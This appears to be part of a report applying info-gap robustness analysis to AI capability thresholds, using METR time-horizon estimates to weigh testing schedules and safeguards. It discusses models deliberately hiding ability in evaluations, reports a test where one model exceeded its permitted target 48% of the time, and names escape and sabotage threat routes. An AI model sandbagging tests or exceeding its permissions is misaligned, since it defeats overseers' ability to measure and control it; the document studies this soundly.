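These figures are alert thresholds like those Google DeepMind uses, except that each allows for a stated size of error. A developer that requires a robustness of 0.5 could keep a 27-hour model without new safeguards if it tested monthly, but not if it tested every three months.

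### How the result depends on the inputs

METR has published several doubling times, depending on the years and tasks it included. METR (2026), in a January update that expanded its set of tasks, gives about 7 months for its original trend from 2019 to 2025. With the expanded set, it found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. With the other inputs unchanged, the robustness would be:

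| Estimated doubling time | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.53 |
| 131 days | 0.38 |
| 3.6 months | 0.32 |
| 89 days | 0.24 |

Robustness also depends on the relative weights of the errors. If the growth rate can be wrong by 2h while ability and threshold can be wrong by h, robustness in the base case falls from 0.32 to about 0.25. If growth has a tenth of the others' weight, robustness rises to 0.42.

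Some evidence supports a low weight on growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 10% figure describes how well the data determine past growth. Doubling times ranging from 7 months to 89 days show that growth varies a lot between periods, so a developer should not assume that growth over its next three months is known to within 10%.

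Even measuring ability errors as factors is debatable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, equal factors corresponded to roughly equal steps in difficulty, which supports the scale used here. But METR's earlier set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not show whether the pattern continues up to 100 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

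The made-up threshold affects robustness as much as anything else does. Robustness is 0.18 for a threshold of 75 hours, 0.52 for 150 and 0.68 for 200. A developer who doesn't know whether the danger begins at 75 or 200 hours therefore learns little from the figure of 0.32, although monthly tests would still have an advantage.

### Sudden gains

The calculation assumes that ability grows smoothly, even when it grows faster than expected. A new training method could produce a jump instead. In the base case, a one-off jump of 50% before the next test reduces robustness from 0.32 to 0.13, and a doubling reduces it to 0.02.

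Monthly tests and the 188-hour safeguards both had a robustness of 0.64, but if ability suddenly doubles, robustness falls to 0.21 for the tests and 0.29 for the safeguards. The safeguards do better because their higher threshold leaves room for a jump whenever it comes, while a test does not protect against a jump that happens the following day.

Something like this may already have happened with a narrower ability, how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes by September 2026, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra answered nearly everything correctly on 10 of the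 37 sets of questions. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer questions, and assuming Astra would score zero on them, lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. But even the low end of the paper's range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

An analyst could add possible jumps to the info-gap model, but would have to decide how large a jump counts as equal to, say, a 30% error in the growth rate. Since jumps often come with new models, a simpler precaution is to test each new model before anyone uses it, rather than on a fixed schedule. This would still miss jumps in an existing model's capability that come from better tools or prompting.

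### Models that recognize tests

The info-gap condition treats hidden ability as a fixed factor. This is reasonable when poor prompting or too few attempts hide the ability, but not when a model deliberately hides more of its ability as it improves.

Suppose a model conceals any ability above 30 hours. Its true horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, so it passes 100 hours in just under seven months. A developer testing monthly would measure 30 hours six times before then and calculate a robustness of 0.57 each time. More tests would increase the developer's confidence without correcting the error, because all the tests share it.

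In this example, the developer should become suspicious when growth stops. METR made similar checks in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, comparing the measured horizon with the earlier trend and with other benchmarks. It also read the model's written reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but it called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like. A model that hid a growing share of its ability could still appear to improve at a believable rate.

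A developer should treat the calculated robustness as conditional on its models showing their full abilities in tests, until it has separate evidence that they do.

### Harms outside the calculation

Time horizons are measured mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In its guide to the measure, METR says it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a 27-hour horizon might be far more or far less capable at manipulating people or planning a biological attack. Growth rates may also differ between kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that it may not extend to other work.

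For some harms, 27 hours could be an overestimate. Models are weaker at work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Harm depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI tested whether models faced with difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A calculation based only on ability would rate GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, as closer to danger, although it behaved much better on this test.

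Developers can add a separate requirement for each harm they can measure and use the lowest of the resulting robustness values. They would still have to leave out some harms, including any that nobody has imagined. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report covered two routes to disaster: faster AI research and models that survive independently of people. It left out sabotage inside AI companies, partly because METR had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to include.

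### Choosing a favourable estimate

A developer that wants to avoid delay has a motive to choose inputs that make the margin look large. It does not need to invent any. METR's March review found that reasonable alternative ways of fitting the data would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Applying these changes to the 27-hour estimate, and choosing among METR's doubling times, gives very different results:

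| Choice of inputs | Measured horizon | Doubling time | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 17.6 hours | 7 months | 0.82 |
| Base case | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 0.32 |
| Unfavourable | 39.7 hours | 89 days | 0.08 |

The adjustments come from analyses of earlier or different data and might be smaller for the newest models. Even so, published figures produce a tenfold difference in robustness, which shows how much freedom a developer would have.

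Individual tasks can also have a large effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that some widely discussed horizons depended on only about 14 tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the drop probably showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

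A subtler way to get a favourable result is to measure ability in one unit and the threshold in another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If a developer divided the 27 hours by 33 to reflect real work but left the threshold at 100 hours, the robustness would rise to about 2.7. If it divided both by 33, the robustness would still be 0.32. Real work may well be a better guide to danger than benchmark tasks, but a developer that measures ability by real work has to set the threshold by real work too.

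### Fixing the estimates in advance

A developer could commit to its inputs before seeing the test results. It would then be unable to switch to a longer doubling time once a model came close to the threshold.

But good estimates change quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the previous best result, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours. The 27 hours reported in November is much closer to the original forecast, but METR had introduced harder tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A developer that had committed to METR's original 7-month trend would now calculate a robustness of 0.53 instead of 0.32.

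Some changes correct mistakes that would have remained if the numbers had been set in advance. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in its statistical method that had inflated recent horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by 20%. Its January update had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

Fixing the method and the rule for updating it makes more sense. A developer could promise to use the latest independent horizon and the shortest doubling time among several named sources. Whenever it changed the method, it would publish the robustness under the old and new versions. The developer could still time the change to its advantage, but outsiders would see how the change affected the robustness.

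### Using several independent estimates

If one evaluator puts the horizon at 27 hours and another at 40, the developer could calculate the robustness from each estimate and act on the lower result. One mistake or biased evaluator would then be less likely to produce false confidence. But the highest estimate is likely to rise as the developer collects more of them, so one careless evaluation could hold up a safe model.

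The estimates may also be less independent than they look, because evaluators who use the same tasks share the errors in those tasks. METR notes in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that its measurement errors for different models are highly correlated for this reason. The report's conclusions also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication.

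METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had better protection, since METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check how it had reached them. They still could not do so if several evaluators worked under the same restrictions.

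### Basing the error scale on past errors

A record of past errors would give the horizon of uncertainty, h, a practical meaning. The measured horizon has often been uncertain by a factor of 2. The original doubling time of 7 months is almost twice the current 3.6 months, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated growth by nearly a factor of 2. It is therefore reasonable to weight the two errors equally, and h = 1 then means errors about as large as those in the record.

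On that scale, the base case can withstand errors only about a third as large as past ones, and monthly tests raise this to about two-thirds. To withstand errors as large as past ones, the developer would have to act at a measured horizon of 8 hours with tests every three months, or 17 hours with monthly tests, and a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours is already past both thresholds.

But there is no such record for the threshold, because nobody has observed the ability at which this kind of harm begins. The calculation above guesses that the threshold could also be wrong by a factor of 2. The forecasting record is also short. In its 2025 report, METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours by April 2026, but it had been making such projections for only about eight months. By February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval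 from 5.3 to 66 hours. A competitor had therefore nearly reached the projection's upper limit, although the forecast didn't fail, because the limit applied only to OpenAI's models.

Past forecasts have also overestimated growth. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over 2 hours. A developer needs to record such overestimates too, or its error scale will make growth look more dangerous than the evidence supports. Even a complete record can't rule out a larger error next time. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one.

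### Publishing the whole curve

A developer could publish robustness curves for a range of thresholds, test intervals and growth rates instead of a single robustness value. Readers who disagree about where the danger begins could then look up the robustness for their own threshold. Publishing the data and code would let outsiders try other assumptions. METR already publishes both for its time horizons, which allowed ErnestScribbler to check them.

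A curve also shows how much a developer can safely claim. In *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness*, Ben-Haim (2026) argues that a more informative statement is less reliable under certain conditions. The claim that a model will stay below 100 hours for three months gives a regulator more information than the claim that it will stay below 200, but its robustness is lower (0.32 versus 0.68) if both limits could be too high by the same factor as before.

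Publication makes selective reporting harder but does not prevent it, because a company can still emphasize the curve it likes best. Some inputs may also be commercially sensitive. Anthropic said it had removed material from METR's assessment to avoid helping other AI developers progress faster, and detailed growth forecasts could raise the same concern. A company could give the full inputs to an outside evaluator and let the evaluator publish only the curves. The public would then have to trust the evaluator's choice of inputs, so the evaluator should at least publish the range it considered and how much the result varied across that range.
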